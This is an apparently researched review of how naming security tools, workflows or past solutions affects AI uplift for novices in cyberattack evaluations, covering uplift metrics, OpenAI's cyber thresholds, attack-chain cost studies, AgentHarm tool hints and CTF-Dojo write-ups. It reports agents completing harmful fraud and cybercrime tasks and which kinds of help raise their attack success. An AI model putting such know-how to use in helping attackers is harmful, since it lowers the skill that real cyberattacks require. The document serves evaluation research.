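# Measuring how much named tools and frameworks help low-skill users in dangerous-capability evaluations

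## Uplift, low-skill users and named tools

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do, or help a person do, something that could cause serious harm. AI developers, government institutes and academic groups run these evaluations on language models, and cyberattacks are one of the main subjects. In many evaluations, the model works alone and the evaluators count its successes. In others, researchers measure uplift, which is how much further people get with the model than other people get without it. Part of the uplift may come from the model itself, and part from somebody having named the right security program or method. The distinction matters most for people with little skill in security, who are the least likely to know the names.

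### The tests and their vocabulary

Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, list the main kinds of cyber test: capture-the-flag exercises, quizzes on security knowledge, uplift studies with human users, "cyber ranges" that simulate larger networks, and forecasts of how AI will change attackers' costs. In a capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge, the player must recover a hidden string, the flag, from a deliberately vulnerable system. The flag makes scoring simple. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) used 39 challenges from Cybench, a collection taken from four security competitions. It gave the AI a command line, Python and three chances to submit each flag, then ran every challenge three times and averaged the results.

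The AI in such a test is usually an agent, a language model that issues a command, reads the output and decides what to do next. The harness is the software that runs this loop, passes tool results back to the model and limits its time or tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes). Scaffolding is a broader term for everything around a model that helps it act, including instructions, documents, tools and the harness. Usage varies. The AI developer Anthropic treats "agent harness" and "scaffold" as synonyms, while Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* reserves "scaffolding" for the instructions, tool descriptions and output format, and "harness" for the loop. Two studies described as changing the scaffold may therefore have changed different things.

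Security professionals also have standard names for the parts of an attack. The attack chain is the sequence of stages from first contact with a target to the attacker's goal. Rodriguez and colleagues use a version with seven stages, beginning with reconnaissance. MITRE ATT&CK is a public catalogue of attackers' tactics (aims such as getting initial access) and techniques (methods such as a targeted phishing email). For measuring uplift, a named tool is any security program, framework or workflow identified by name, whether or not the agent can run it, so ATT&CK counts even though it contains nothing to run.

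### Defining uplift

Uplift is the change in a user's chance of success that a given form of help causes:

uplift = P(success with help) − P(success at baseline)

The baseline is what the same user could achieve without the help under test, usually with internet search alone. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, describe uplift in safety terms as the marginal increase in a person's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already allow.

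Organisations use "uplift" loosely. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research organisation RAND applies it to any gain in human performance from AI, the UK's AI Security Institute ties it to misuse by bad actors, and OpenAI has used it for changes between versions of a model. The same paper objects that the word presupposes improvement. The result of the subtraction above can be negative, for example if a name sends an agent after the wrong program. Some evaluations have no human user. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) used CTF runs by agents as a proxy for the uplift that human attackers would get. Such runs measure what the system can do, so applying the results to people requires assuming that a person could get the agent running and use its output.

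A baseline without AI is hard to set up. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, interviewed 16 people who run these trials and found that some gave the comparison group only basic search or other non-AI tools, while others gave it human experts or alternative software. The baseline also changes as AI is added to everyday tools. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, warns that people in the comparison group may cheat by using commercial AI tools after hours, which would make the measured uplift too small.

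What the user already has also matters. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, studied planning for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks and separated help with writing a plan from scratch ("generative" uplift) from help with revising an existing one ("revisionist" uplift). To measure revisionist uplift, they compared the plans people wrote without the model on day one with the same people's revisions using the model on day two. No group revised its plans without the model, so some of the improvement could have come from the second day of work.

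Uplift depends partly on how hard the task is, and will be close to zero on a task that everyone fails or everyone completes, with or without help. Rodriguez and colleagues ran an older Google model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, on 50 challenges. It solved 4 of the 8 easy ones and 1 of the 12 hard ones, so its overall success rate would mean little without the mix of difficulties. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* grades cyber tasks by how much experience a human expert would need to complete them, from under a year to ten years or more.

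A low-skill user is a person without working knowledge of offensive security, called a "novice" when recruited for a study. Low-skill users usually have some skill. In chemistry, for example, Gupta and colleagues required their "non-experts" to have taken at least one college-level course but not completed a degree in the field. Developers' risk thresholds also differ in the attacker they describe, and one quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) refers to an attacker with undergraduate-level understanding of cyber operations. Skill with AI is separate from skill in security. One practitioner whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed expected little uplift for someone who had never used generative AI, and more for the same person six months later.

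Average uplift across a mixed group can be near zero even when some people gain a lot and others do worse. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recommends reporting uplift separately by user group and level of expertise.

### Points, ratios, steps and hours

Suppose help raises one group's success rate from 1% to 5% and another's from 40% to 60%. The second group gains more in percentage points (20 against 4), but the first gains more as a ratio (5 times its original rate against 1.5 times).

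Vaccaro and colleagues prefer the ratio, U = (success of human with AI) ÷ (success of human alone), because it has no units and so can be compared across tasks. When nobody succeeds unaided, U is infinite, which they treat as a sign that the AI has given the user a new capability. In a small trial, an infinite U can arise by chance. If the true unaided success rate is 5%, a comparison group of 20 people will have no successes more than one time in three. Ratios of different quantities are also easy to confuse. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) divides risk with AI by risk without it, and a doubling of risk is a different finding from a doubling of one user's chance of success.

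A pass-or-fail result doesn't record partial progress. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues for measuring success at several points along a task. That would show, for instance, whether people using a named tool got past the opening stage but then got stuck.

Rodriguez and colleagues distinguish capability uplift, where more people can mount a sophisticated attack, from throughput uplift, where attackers work faster or at larger scale. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a RAND trial that measured both. The estimated gain in completing the easiest attack chain was 18 points for novices and 5 for technical participants, and novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI. Most of the trial's estimates were not statistically significant.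 The difference in speed is also hard to interpret, because the novices who finished with AI may include some who would never have finished without it, so the two groups of finishers may not be comparable.

### How a name reaches the work

In the prompt, a user can name a specific scanner or framework for the agent to use, but this takes knowledge.

A user who describes a goal to a model can get back the name of the program that professionals use for it, then install and run that program. The user doesn't need to know the name beforehand, but still has to recognise good advice and carry it out.

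A developer can also build the tool into the harness, in which case the user may never learn its name. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) describes a person with no hacking experience who worked with a ready-made security agent framework and solved four of the five CTF challenges in the paper's comparison with human competitors. She was a systems engineer by background, and a single case with no comparison run does not show how much she, the model and the framework each contributed.

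Names also arrive with varying amounts of other material. The level of help is how much somebody supplies beyond the goal itself.

| Level of help | What it adds to the goal | What the user or agent still has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Name | The name of a program or framework | When and how to use it, and what its output means |
| Ordered workflow | The stages and their order | How to carry out each stage |
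| Written procedures | Instructions for each stage | How to run them, and what to do when one fails |
| Working tool | An installed program that the agent can call | Which call to make, and when |
| Toolkit | Software that turns a plan into actions | What to aim for, and whether it worked |

This ordering is only rough, because an agent may have an installed program and not know how to use it, or have excellent instructions for a program it lacks. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) make similar distinctions in *SoK*, a survey of agent "skills". They define a tool as a single operation with no decision-making, and a plan as a one-off breakdown of a task that something else must carry out. A skill combines a procedure with conditions for using it, a rule for when to stop and a way for the agent to call it. Developers often distribute skills as skill files, which are written instructions, sometimes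 with scripts, that an agent loads for a type of task.

*Cybench* (2024) already tested something close to the workflow level, comparing agents with and without guidance that broke each challenge into intermediate steps. It also found that the scaffold's effect depended on the model.

The higher levels usually include the lower ones. A toolkit, for example, includes the names of its tools, working code and often a set order of steps. When researchers compare an agent that has a toolkit with one that has none, they measure the combined effect of all of these, and the names might account for nearly all of the gain or almost none of it.

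### An invented example

The figures in this table are made up. They give a novice's chance of completing some fixed task with each of two models.

| | No AI | AI, goal only | AI, goal and named tools | Total uplift | Part due to naming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 5% | 20% | 35% | 30 points | 15 points |
| Stronger model | 5% | 60% | 62% | 57 points | 2 points |

With the weaker model, naming the tool accounts for half of the 30-point difference between the two extremes, 5% and 35%. A researcher who tested only those extremes would credit the model with all 30 points. With the stronger model, testing only the extremes would cause little error.

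The choice of measure matters here too. Vaccaro and colleagues give U ≥ 5 as an example of the smallest effect that should worry a safety evaluator. The weaker model has a ratio of 4 when the novice supplies only the goal and 7 when the novice also names the tools, so naming the tools would be enough to put it above that threshold. The stronger model is far above the threshold in both cases, at 12 and 12.4.

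Naming tools may become less useful as models improve because the stronger model may pick suitable tools without prompting or write its own code instead. Its remaining failures may also have causes that naming a tool would not fix. A lack of room for improvement does not explain the drop, because the stronger model still fails 40% of attempts when no tool is named. Naming a tool prevents 15 of every 80 failures with the weaker model and 2 of every 40 with the stronger one.

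### The problem of who knows the names

The 35% in the table is the success rate for a novice who was given the right names by someone else. Low-skill users mostly cannot supply those names on their own. If they came up with the right names one time in ten, and wrong names had no effect, the success rate with the weaker model would be 21.5%, and naming tools would add 1.5 percentage points instead of 15.

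So the names have to come from somewhere else. If the same model can provide them when asked only for help with the goal, their value is already included in the 20%, as part of the model's contribution. If they come from a public guide, a person with only a search engine could have read it too, and the baseline should rise to match. They can also come from a ready-made package, built with someone else's expertise, that the user buys or downloads. For example, AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release for the international report, mentions underground marketplaces that sell pre-packaged AI tools and so lower the skill an attack requires.

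An evaluator may still have good reason to put expert-chosen tool names in a prompt. Elicitation means trying to get a model's best performance, and a test that leaves out easy improvements may understate the danger. The result then describes what a knowledgeable user could do with the model, or what a novice could do once the knowledge has spread. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that people often conflate how well users do with AI now with how well they would do after a few years of practice, and including tool names can cause the same confusion.

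### An experiment that would isolate naming

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend at least three conditions for any uplift study: people alone, AI alone, and people with AI. They also advise varying the scaffolding and the participants' training. Naming tools is not a separate factor in their design, but researchers could easily add it. They would recruit novices, technically trained people and security professionals, and randomly assign the members of each group to different levels of help.

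Four conditions are essential within each group: search alone, search with a list of tool names, AI with only the goal, and AI with the goal and the same list. The search-with-names condition is easy to forget, and without it nobody can tell whether the names need the AI at all. With it, two differences are available:

value of names with AI = P(AI + names) − P(AI)

value of names without AI = P(search + names) − P(search)

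If the novices in the invented example rose from 5% to 12% with search and a list of names, they could have gained 7 of the 15 points without any model. Further conditions would add a workflow, then procedures, then tools.

Everything else has to stay fixed, including the model version, the time and token limits, and above all the installed software. If only the group given tool names also has the programs installed, the experiment measures the effect of having working tools, not the effect of the names. The groups without names should get neutral text of similar length, in case a longer prompt helps by itself. Session records would show how often the AI chose the listed tools unprompted, and how often novices received the list but never passed it on to the AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* distinguishes the effect of offering help from the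 effect of using it, and the two could differ greatly for novices.

Comparing the user groups would show who gains most from being given a tool's name, which an average across groups can't show. Novices should gain most if the name makes up for knowledge they lack. If users need knowledge to exploit the name, the technically trained should gain more, and providing names would widen the gap between them and the novices.

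Measuring these effects requires large trials. Vaccaro and colleagues want trials with a 95% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5% significance level. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, that takes about 225 people in each condition for the 15-point effect of naming in the example, and more than 15,000 for the 2-point effect. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a stricter 0.5% level for new causal claims, which raises the 225 to about 340. The disagreement is over which mistake is worse, since Vaccaro and colleagues would rather raise a false alarm than miss a dangerous model. The 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had a median of 110 participants in total.

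Agents are much cheaper to run by the thousand than human participants. Researchers can do an ablation, in which they add or remove one component, such as a line of tool names, and hold the rest fixed. This can isolate the effect of a name on an agent quite cleanly, but it doesn't test whether a novice would have known the name.

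## How thresholds and risk models define uplift

AI developers decide which safeguards a model needs by comparing its test results with capability thresholds set in advance. A threshold's wording determines whether help for low-skill users counts, what the evaluator compares that help with, and whether the model may use ready-made tools during the test. Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI publish frameworks with such thresholds. The wording can differ even within one company's framework. OpenAI's, which draws partly on Meta's, describes novices in its main biological threshold but not in its cyber thresholds.

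### OpenAI's thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical, for each type of risk it tracks. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level also needs them during development.

OpenAI's High threshold for biological and chemical weapons is close to a definition of uplift for low-skill users. A model reaches it by giving novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" compared with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. OpenAI counts anyone with a basic relevant technical background as a novice. Fixing the baseline at 2021 stops it from rising as search engines add AI, but also excludes all ordinary guides and programs published since, so an evaluator could credit the model with help that a novice might have got elsewhere.

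The High threshold for cyber has neither the novice nor the 2021 comparison. A model reaches it if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". The framework lists two ways of doing so: automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. (The year 2021 does appear in OpenAI's general criteria for choosing which risks to track, cyber included.)

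A model can also reach the Critical cyber level in two ways. The first is to use tools to find and exploit "zero-day" flaws, which the software's maker doesn't yet know about, in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention. The second is to devise and carry out new attack strategies "given only a high level desired goal". A model that succeeded only after someone named the right framework would not qualify the second way, but it might qualify the first way. Financial Express' *OpenAI’s Astra crosses a critical cybersecurity threshold. Here’s why it matters* reports that Amelia Glaese, an OpenAI vice president, said the company's Astra model could find and exploit unknown flaws when it had the right tools and access.

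For every level, OpenAI tests with the "best presently-available scaffolds" and a version of the model that almost never refuses, to approximate the most that attackers could get out of it. Because scaffolds keep improving, the company treats any single result as a lower bound. A new agent can also trigger a fresh assessment if it is a large enough advance. A High rating doesn't show how much a novice with an ordinary chat window would gain, because the tests estimate what attackers could do with the best tools and few refusals.

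Critics have asked whether the cyber High threshold covers help that falls short of automation. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, points out that models might massively boost human attackers before they automate anything. The framework's phrase "including by automating" may allow for such help. In a later post on cyber resilience, OpenAI read the threshold more broadly, to include models that "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites. On that reading, helping a person counts, but only with sophisticated operations. A model that made thousands of novices competent at simple attacks might still fall below High, unless OpenAI treated the shortage of skilled attackers as one of the bottlenecks.

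A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, explains how the company meets Californian and EU law. It lists lower barriers to entry for malicious actors among the cyber risks, but its cyber tiers don't mention novices. Tier 1 covers help equivalent to public resources, along with technical help that uses known attack methods. Naming a well-known scanner would normally fall under Tier 1. Tier 2 repeats the language of the High threshold but specifies that the uplift must go to "small organizations". Tier 3 repeats the Critical threshold.

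| OpenAI threshold | User described | Comparison | Must the model act alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical, High | Novices with a basic technical background | Tools available in 2021 | No |
| Cyber, High | None | Existing bottlenecks | Both listed routes involve automation |
| Cyber, Critical | None | None | Yes, though one route allows tools |
| Governance framework, cyber Tier 1 | None | Public resources | No |
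| Governance framework, cyber Tier 2 | Small organisations | Existing bottlenecks | Both listed routes involve automation |

The High and Critical wording dates from April 2025 and may not last. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin reported in August 2026 that a new version was under way. OpenAI was still using the two levels in November 2026, when it rated GPT-6 Cyber as Critical and its predecessor as High, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. A rating can also reflect uncertainty about a model's capabilities. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said only that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra. It declared the threshold crossed more than three weeks later.

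### Pricing an attack stage by stage

A threshold is either met or not, but Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind wanted to know how much AI lowers the cost of an attack, and at which stage.

The researchers first drew up seven typical attack chains, including phishing, malware, denial of service and zero-day attacks. They based these on more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and on Google's files on past incidents. They favoured types that are common, do serious damage and seem likely to benefit from AI.

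To find the expensive stages, the researchers then asked ten offensive-security experts at Google to each study two past attacks from a list of thirteen, which included Stuxnet, WannaCry and the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid. For each stage, the experts estimated the working days and money that a median Google security expert would need to repeat it without AI. The researchers priced the expert's time at $500,000 a year and called a stage a bottleneck if it made up at least 10% of the attack's total cost.

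Weaponization (preparing the malicious code) took 36% of the resources on average and was a bottleneck in nine of the thirteen cases. Reconnaissance took 19% and was a bottleneck in seven. Installing the code on the victim's system took only 3%. If AI halved the resources needed for weaponization and changed nothing else, an attack with average shares would take about 18% fewer resources overall. Halving the resources needed for installation would save less than 2%.

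These averages are based on few cases. The last stage, in which attackers carry out their goal, cost $525,000 on average, but only $16,500 without the SolarWinds espionage campaign.

After identifying the bottlenecks, the team chose its 50 CTF challenges from Pattern Labs' private library, each testing at least one bottleneck skill. The agent received the attacker's goal, details of the environment and instructions for using its tools, and could issue up to 30 commands. The framework proposes several measures of how much easier AI makes an attack: the time taken, the success rate, how easily the AI can repeat a task against many targets, and how much expertise the user still needs. It suggests judging expertise by how complex the prompt has to be. By that measure, a model that works only when the prompt names the right program helps the attacker less.

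The published results are success rates. Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of the 50 challenges. It succeeded in 40% of attempts at avoiding detection and attribution, 30% at malware development, 11% at reconnaissance and 6% at exploiting vulnerabilities. The researchers converted these rates into a heatmap of potential savings by attack type and stage, and gave no numerical score. The conversion takes judgement. An AI that completes 30% of malware tasks doesn't make malware 30% cheaper, because an attacker still has to find out which attempts worked.

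Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that AI at the time mainly gave attackers more speed and scale. That conclusion is outdated now that OpenAI has rated two models as Critical, but the failures they recorded still bear on named tools. Gemini often got a command's options wrong or invented parameters, and naming the program would not have prevented that. It also fell back on generic strategies, and naming a tool might have helped there.

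The larger problem for low-skill users is the baseline, because the survey priced the work of an expert who already knows the standard tools. A novice may spend most of the time finding out which program to use, and the survey doesn't account for that time.

### Nine risk models

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, published in December 2025 by the research organisation SaferAI and others, goes beyond the attacker's costs to the victims' losses. For each type of attack, it estimates four quantities and multiplies them:

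expected yearly harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × harm per successful attack

The researchers built nine models, each combining an attacker, a target and a method. They graded attackers from OC1 (amateurs) to OC5 (the most capable states). Three models cover less skilled attackers: phishing by OC1 attackers, data theft by OC2 attackers using bought passwords, and OC2 "access brokers", who break into systems and sell the way in. The others cover denial of service, ransomware against small and large companies, sabotage of small and large infrastructure sites, and espionage. One selection rule was that AI should offer more than negligible uplift, which partly explains why the study found uplift in most scenarios.

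The researchers took the steps of each attack scenario from ATT&CK, keeping those of its 14 tactics where failure would ruin the whole attack. They then used incident data, case studies and expert review to estimate the attacker's chance of success at each step without useful AI. ATT&CK helped the analysts organise their estimates, but no user or agent received its vocabulary, so the results don't measure how much naming the framework helps.

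To add AI, the study describes a system by the hardest task it can solve on either Cybench or BountyBench, a set of 40 real vulnerabilities for which companies had paid rewards. Experts then estimate what an attacker with such a system could do. The "state of the art" level reflects systems of October 2025, which solved 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench. The "saturated" level represents a hypothetical AI that solves every task on both.

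The estimates came from a Delphi study, in which experts answer separately, discuss their reasons and then answer again. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts approached took part. For each answer, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between them. The panel covered only one scenario, ransomware against small companies, which required 50 such answers from each expert.

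For the other eight, the researchers prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five invented specialists with different backgrounds, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values. Finally, a computer simulation drew thousands of values from the estimates to produce a range for the total harm.

### Why help at an easy stage adds little

The models assume that an attack succeeds only if every step does, so its chance of success is the product of the chances at each step, given that the earlier steps succeeded.

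| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 | Whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 90% | 80% | 50% | 5% | 1.8% |
| 9 points more at stage 1 | 99% | 80% | 50% | 5% | 2.0% |
| 9 points more at stage 4 | 90% | 80% | 50% | 14% | 5.0% |

The same nine-point gain raises the chance of completing the whole chain by 0.2 points at the easiest stage and by more than 3 points at the hardest. Even perfect help at stage 1 could not raise that chance above 2%. A tool that makes reconnaissance slightly more reliable would therefore barely help an attacker who nearly always fails at exploitation.

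Which stages are easy depends on the user, though. Suppose a novice gets through stage 1 only 30% of the time, because they don't know which program to use, and through the three later stages 40%, 10% and 1% of the time. If hearing the program's name raises stage 1 to 90%, the novice's chance of completing the attack triples from 0.012% to 0.036%, which is still fewer than one attempt in 2,700. The gain could still matter if very many novices tried, which is why the study also estimates the number of attackers and attempts.

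The product rule treats each step as a success or failure, but real steps vary in quality. Good reconnaissance, for instance, leads to a more convincing phishing email later. Some of the study's models therefore set the success probability of reconnaissance at 100% and count its quality in the success probabilities of later steps. In those models, the benefit of a named reconnaissance tool would appear in the later steps, even though the attacker used it during reconnaissance. Google DeepMind's survey, by contrast, would record a saving under reconnaissance.

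### Estimates for less skilled attackers

At the state-of-the-art level, AI raised the estimated total harm in seven of the nine scenarios, including all three with OC1 or OC2 attackers. Amateur phishing had the largest increase. The simulated experts explained that existing models could already write personalised emails and research the people targeted. The number of attacks grew most in amateur phishing and in data theft by OC2 attackers. AI did not improve the chance that a data theft attack would succeed, so the added harm there had to come from other factors, such as more attacks. Across the nine scenarios, the researchers found that AI did not consistently help weaker attackers more than stronger ones.

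Simulated experts produced all the estimates for OC1 and OC2 attackers, so the reliability of those estimates depends on how well the simulation imitates people. In the ransomware scenario, where human estimates are available for comparison, the simulated experts' estimates of the chance of success at each step were within 6% of the humans' on average. Their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower, and the humans' estimates of the increase in total harm were sometimes more than ten times as large as theirs. The simulated experts may therefore have underestimated the effect for amateurs too, but a gap in one ransomware scenario is weak evidence of how large the gap is in phishing.

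Some of the simulated answers also look like errors. The simulated experts sometimes predicted less uplift for a harder benchmark task than for an easier one, although the prompt told them the AI could do both. They also tended to give narrower ranges than the baseline, which can lower the average even when the best guess barely moves. The authors think this contributed to the apparent falls in some factors, including in both OC2 models. I would not read much into the finding that AI failed to improve the success rate for data theft.

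The human panel was also inconsistent. One expert gave a value three times lower than the baseline, apparently without considering it, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI capability. The experts disagreed more about quantities as the benchmark tasks got harder. A few very high estimates pulled the average increase in harm above the middle half of the range. The paper advises against using the exact numbers for decisions and suggests using them only for comparisons and rough priorities.

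### From benchmark scores to real attacks

Success on benchmark tasks may be weak evidence about real attacks. This concern is strongest for amateur phishing, the scenario with the largest estimated uplift, because neither Cybench nor BountyBench tests social engineering. The experts had to infer how well an AI would deceive people from how well it solved technical puzzles.

The study acknowledges that no objective data link a benchmark score to a change in risk, and that controlled trials would be better evidence than expert estimates. It argues for using estimates because trials are expensive and sometimes impossible, since nobody can run a realistic trial of a state's top hackers attacking espionage targets. Experts can also estimate the effect of systems that have not been built yet, while trials can test only existing ones. Other high-risk industries, such as nuclear power, rely on structured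 expert judgement for similar reasons. Publishing the numbers also lets critics identify which estimate they dispute.

This is a good defence of the espionage model but a weaker one of the models of amateurs, because researchers can recruit novices and RAND has already run a trial with them. A trial could check the experts' estimates for today's systems at individual steps, even if forecasts for future systems still depended on judgement. It could not measure how many people decide to become attackers.

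The estimates also assume that attackers have full access to an AI's dangerous capabilities, with no working safeguards, and that defenders don't improve their methods in response. Safeguards or better defenses could reduce the harm. None of the nine models distinguishes attackers who know which tools to ask for from those who don't.

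## Experiments that name tools in the prompt

Few published experiments change the wording of a prompt while keeping the model and its tools the same, and most of those add more to the prompt than the name of a tool.

### AgentHarm's tool hints

*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) tests whether agents will carry out plainly harmful requests in 11 areas, including fraud and cybercrime. It has 110 base tasks, each in four versions: a detailed request and an open-ended one, both with and without a hint. The hint gives the name of the tool the agent must call first and an instruction to go on to the rest. Each task needs two to eight tools, all of them harmless imitations, such as a search function that returns fixed results.

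The hint gives the agent a starting point but doesn't reveal that a tool exists, because an agent of this kind already receives the names and descriptions of its tools. The hint also includes an order to continue, so it could make the agent more willing to act as well as better informed.

Andriushchenko and colleagues scored the agents using a list of checks they wrote for each task, with partial credit for passing only some of them. Most checks are simple code. Where a check depends on meaning, such as whether an email is on topic, a language model answers only that question. A separate language model judge records refusals.

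The benchmark includes harmless counterparts to its tasks. In one, the agent has to find the website of the UK consular office and email a report of a lost passport. The harmful version, a request for a fake passport, has four published checks. The table applies these checks to three imaginary attempts at the harmless task, assuming that the checks count equally and that the order check fails if a tool is missing.

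| What the agent did | Called all the tools | Right order | Right address | Email on topic | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searched, read the website and sent a full report | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 100% |
| Searched, read the website and sent a vague email to the wrong office | Yes | Yes | No | No | 50% |
| Already knew the address and sent a full report without searching | No | No | Yes | Yes | 50% |

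The agent that already knows the address reports the passport lost but scores no higher than the agent that writes to the wrong office. Andriushchenko and colleagues acknowledge that their checks can miss a correct solution reached in an unexpected way. A hint to start with the search tool could raise the first agent's score to 100% without changing the email it sends.

In the original results, which are now dated, GPT-4o scored 48.4% on direct requests and refused 48.9% of the tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 13.5% and refused 85.2%, and Mistral Large 2 scored 82.2% and refused 1.1%. On the tasks they did not refuse, the three models scored 90%, 91% and 83%, so better tool use could have added little. These figures combine prompts with and without hints, so they don't show the effect of the hints.

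GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model, had more room to improve. It often invented the inputs to a tool, or called several tools at once when one needed another's output. Naming the first tool might help the model call tools in the right order, but it would not stop the model from inventing inputs.

Wording can also change how often a model refuses. When Andriushchenko and colleagues asked GPT-4o to describe its planned tool calls before acting, its refusal rate rose from 48.9% to 61.7% and its score fell from 48.4% to 32.8%. Researchers testing the effect of naming tools therefore have to record refusals separately, or they may mistake a change in refusals for a change in ability.

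### What the hints added in 2026

Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful to a Fault*, compared the prompts with and without hints on five newer models. They used 44 of the base tasks, giving 88 prompts of each kind. Besides the harm score, they measured attack success, a yes-or-no judgement of whether the agent completed every stage of the task.

| Model | Harm score, no hint | Harm score, hint | Attack success, no hint | Attack success, hint |
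|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 72.6% | 73.1% | 82.9% | 87.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 59.5% | 63.9% | 67.0% | 69.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 49.9% | 51.8% | 62.6% | 56.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 31.4% | 36.7% | 49.8% | 38.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30.4% | 34.5% | 25.9% | 31.7% |

Talokar and colleagues report that hints raised the harm score by 8.5% on average. This relative figure matches the mean of the five models' proportional gains, which range from 0.7% for Qwen3-Next to 16.9% for GPT-5.1. The average gain is 3.2 percentage points.

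Attack success rose for three models and fell for two, and the average fell by about 0.9 points. GPT-5.1 had both the largest gain in harm score and the largest fall in attack success. Talokar and colleagues suggest that some agents complete a stage from their own knowledge, without calling a tool, and so do well on attack success but poorly on the harm score. The knowledgeable agent in the passport example has the same problem. Some of the 3.2 points may therefore be credit for calling the expected tools rather than for doing more harm.

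The gain is uncertain. The margins of error on the harm scores are between 5 and 8 points, larger than nearly all the differences, and the intervals overlap for every model. All five scores rose, which would happen by chance about one time in 32 if the models' results were independent, but they aren't fully independent because every model worked on the same tasks.

An automated user also wrote the messages to the agents, so the wording may have differed in more than the hint. Talokar and colleagues say the hints approximate an advanced adversary who knows what tools are available. A low-skill user would not usually know this.

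### Past solutions as hints

Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, gave agents far more information than AgentHarm's single-line hints. They supplied write-ups, in which players explain after a competition how they solved a challenge. They tested whether these would produce more successful runs to use as training data for other models.

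The researchers built 658 working CTF challenges from a public teaching archive and collected 8,361 write-ups. Only 150 of the challenges had a matching write-up. For each of those, they removed any flags from one matching write-up, put it in the prompt and told the agent to treat it as inspiration. The model, tools and limits stayed the same.

The table gives each model's success rate without write-ups and the gain in percentage points from adding them. The number of challenges in each category is in brackets.

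| Model | Solved without | Gain, all (658) | Cryptography (228) | Forensics (38) | Binary exploitation (163) | Reverse engineering (123) | Web (21) | Miscellaneous (85) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 36.2% | 10.2 | 9.7 | 7.9 | 6.2 | 8.1 | 14.3 | 22.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.0% | 6.7 | 4.0 | 7.9 | 5.5 | 1.7 | 9.5 | 22.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 30.4% | 3.5 | 3.9 | 2.6 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 19.1 | 4.7 |
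| Qwen3-Coder | 23.9% | 8.6 | 11.4 | 2.6 | 1.2 | 13.0 | 4.8 | 12.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 17.2% | 7.1 | 7.5 | 10.5 | 4.9 | 5.7 | 14.0 | 9.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 12.9% | 8.2 | 11.9 | 5.2 | 3.1 | 4.9 | 4.8 | 15.3 |

Every model improved in every category. On average, the number of solved challenges rose from 168 to 217. Zhuo and colleagues give the increase as 7.4%, meaning percentage points, but it is 29% relative to the original 168.

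These averages understate how much a write-up helped on the challenges that had one. If the 508 challenges without a write-up were unaffected, all 49 extra solutions came from the 150 with one, a gain of about 33 percentage points on those challenges. By the same calculation, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained about 45 percentage points.

The average gain was largest in the miscellaneous category (14.5 points) and smallest in binary exploitation (3.7), where the models also had the lowest success rates. Zhuo and colleagues suggest that write-ups help most where solutions rely on reusable methods. Another possibility is that some categories had more write-ups. The web results are the least reliable because one challenge changes the score by almost five points.

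Stronger models did not consistently gain less from help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the most challenges unaided and also gained the most, perhaps because adapting another person's solution takes some ability. This is a reason not to assume that all help loses value as models improve, although a stronger model may still have less need of a tool's name alone.

A write-up can supply the tools, the order of the steps and the reasoning. It covers the exact challenge the agent faces, whereas a skill file covers a type of task. The gain from write-ups is therefore probably close to an upper limit on what tool names alone could have added. Some of that gain shouldn't count as uplift from AI, because many write-ups are public and so belong in the baseline.

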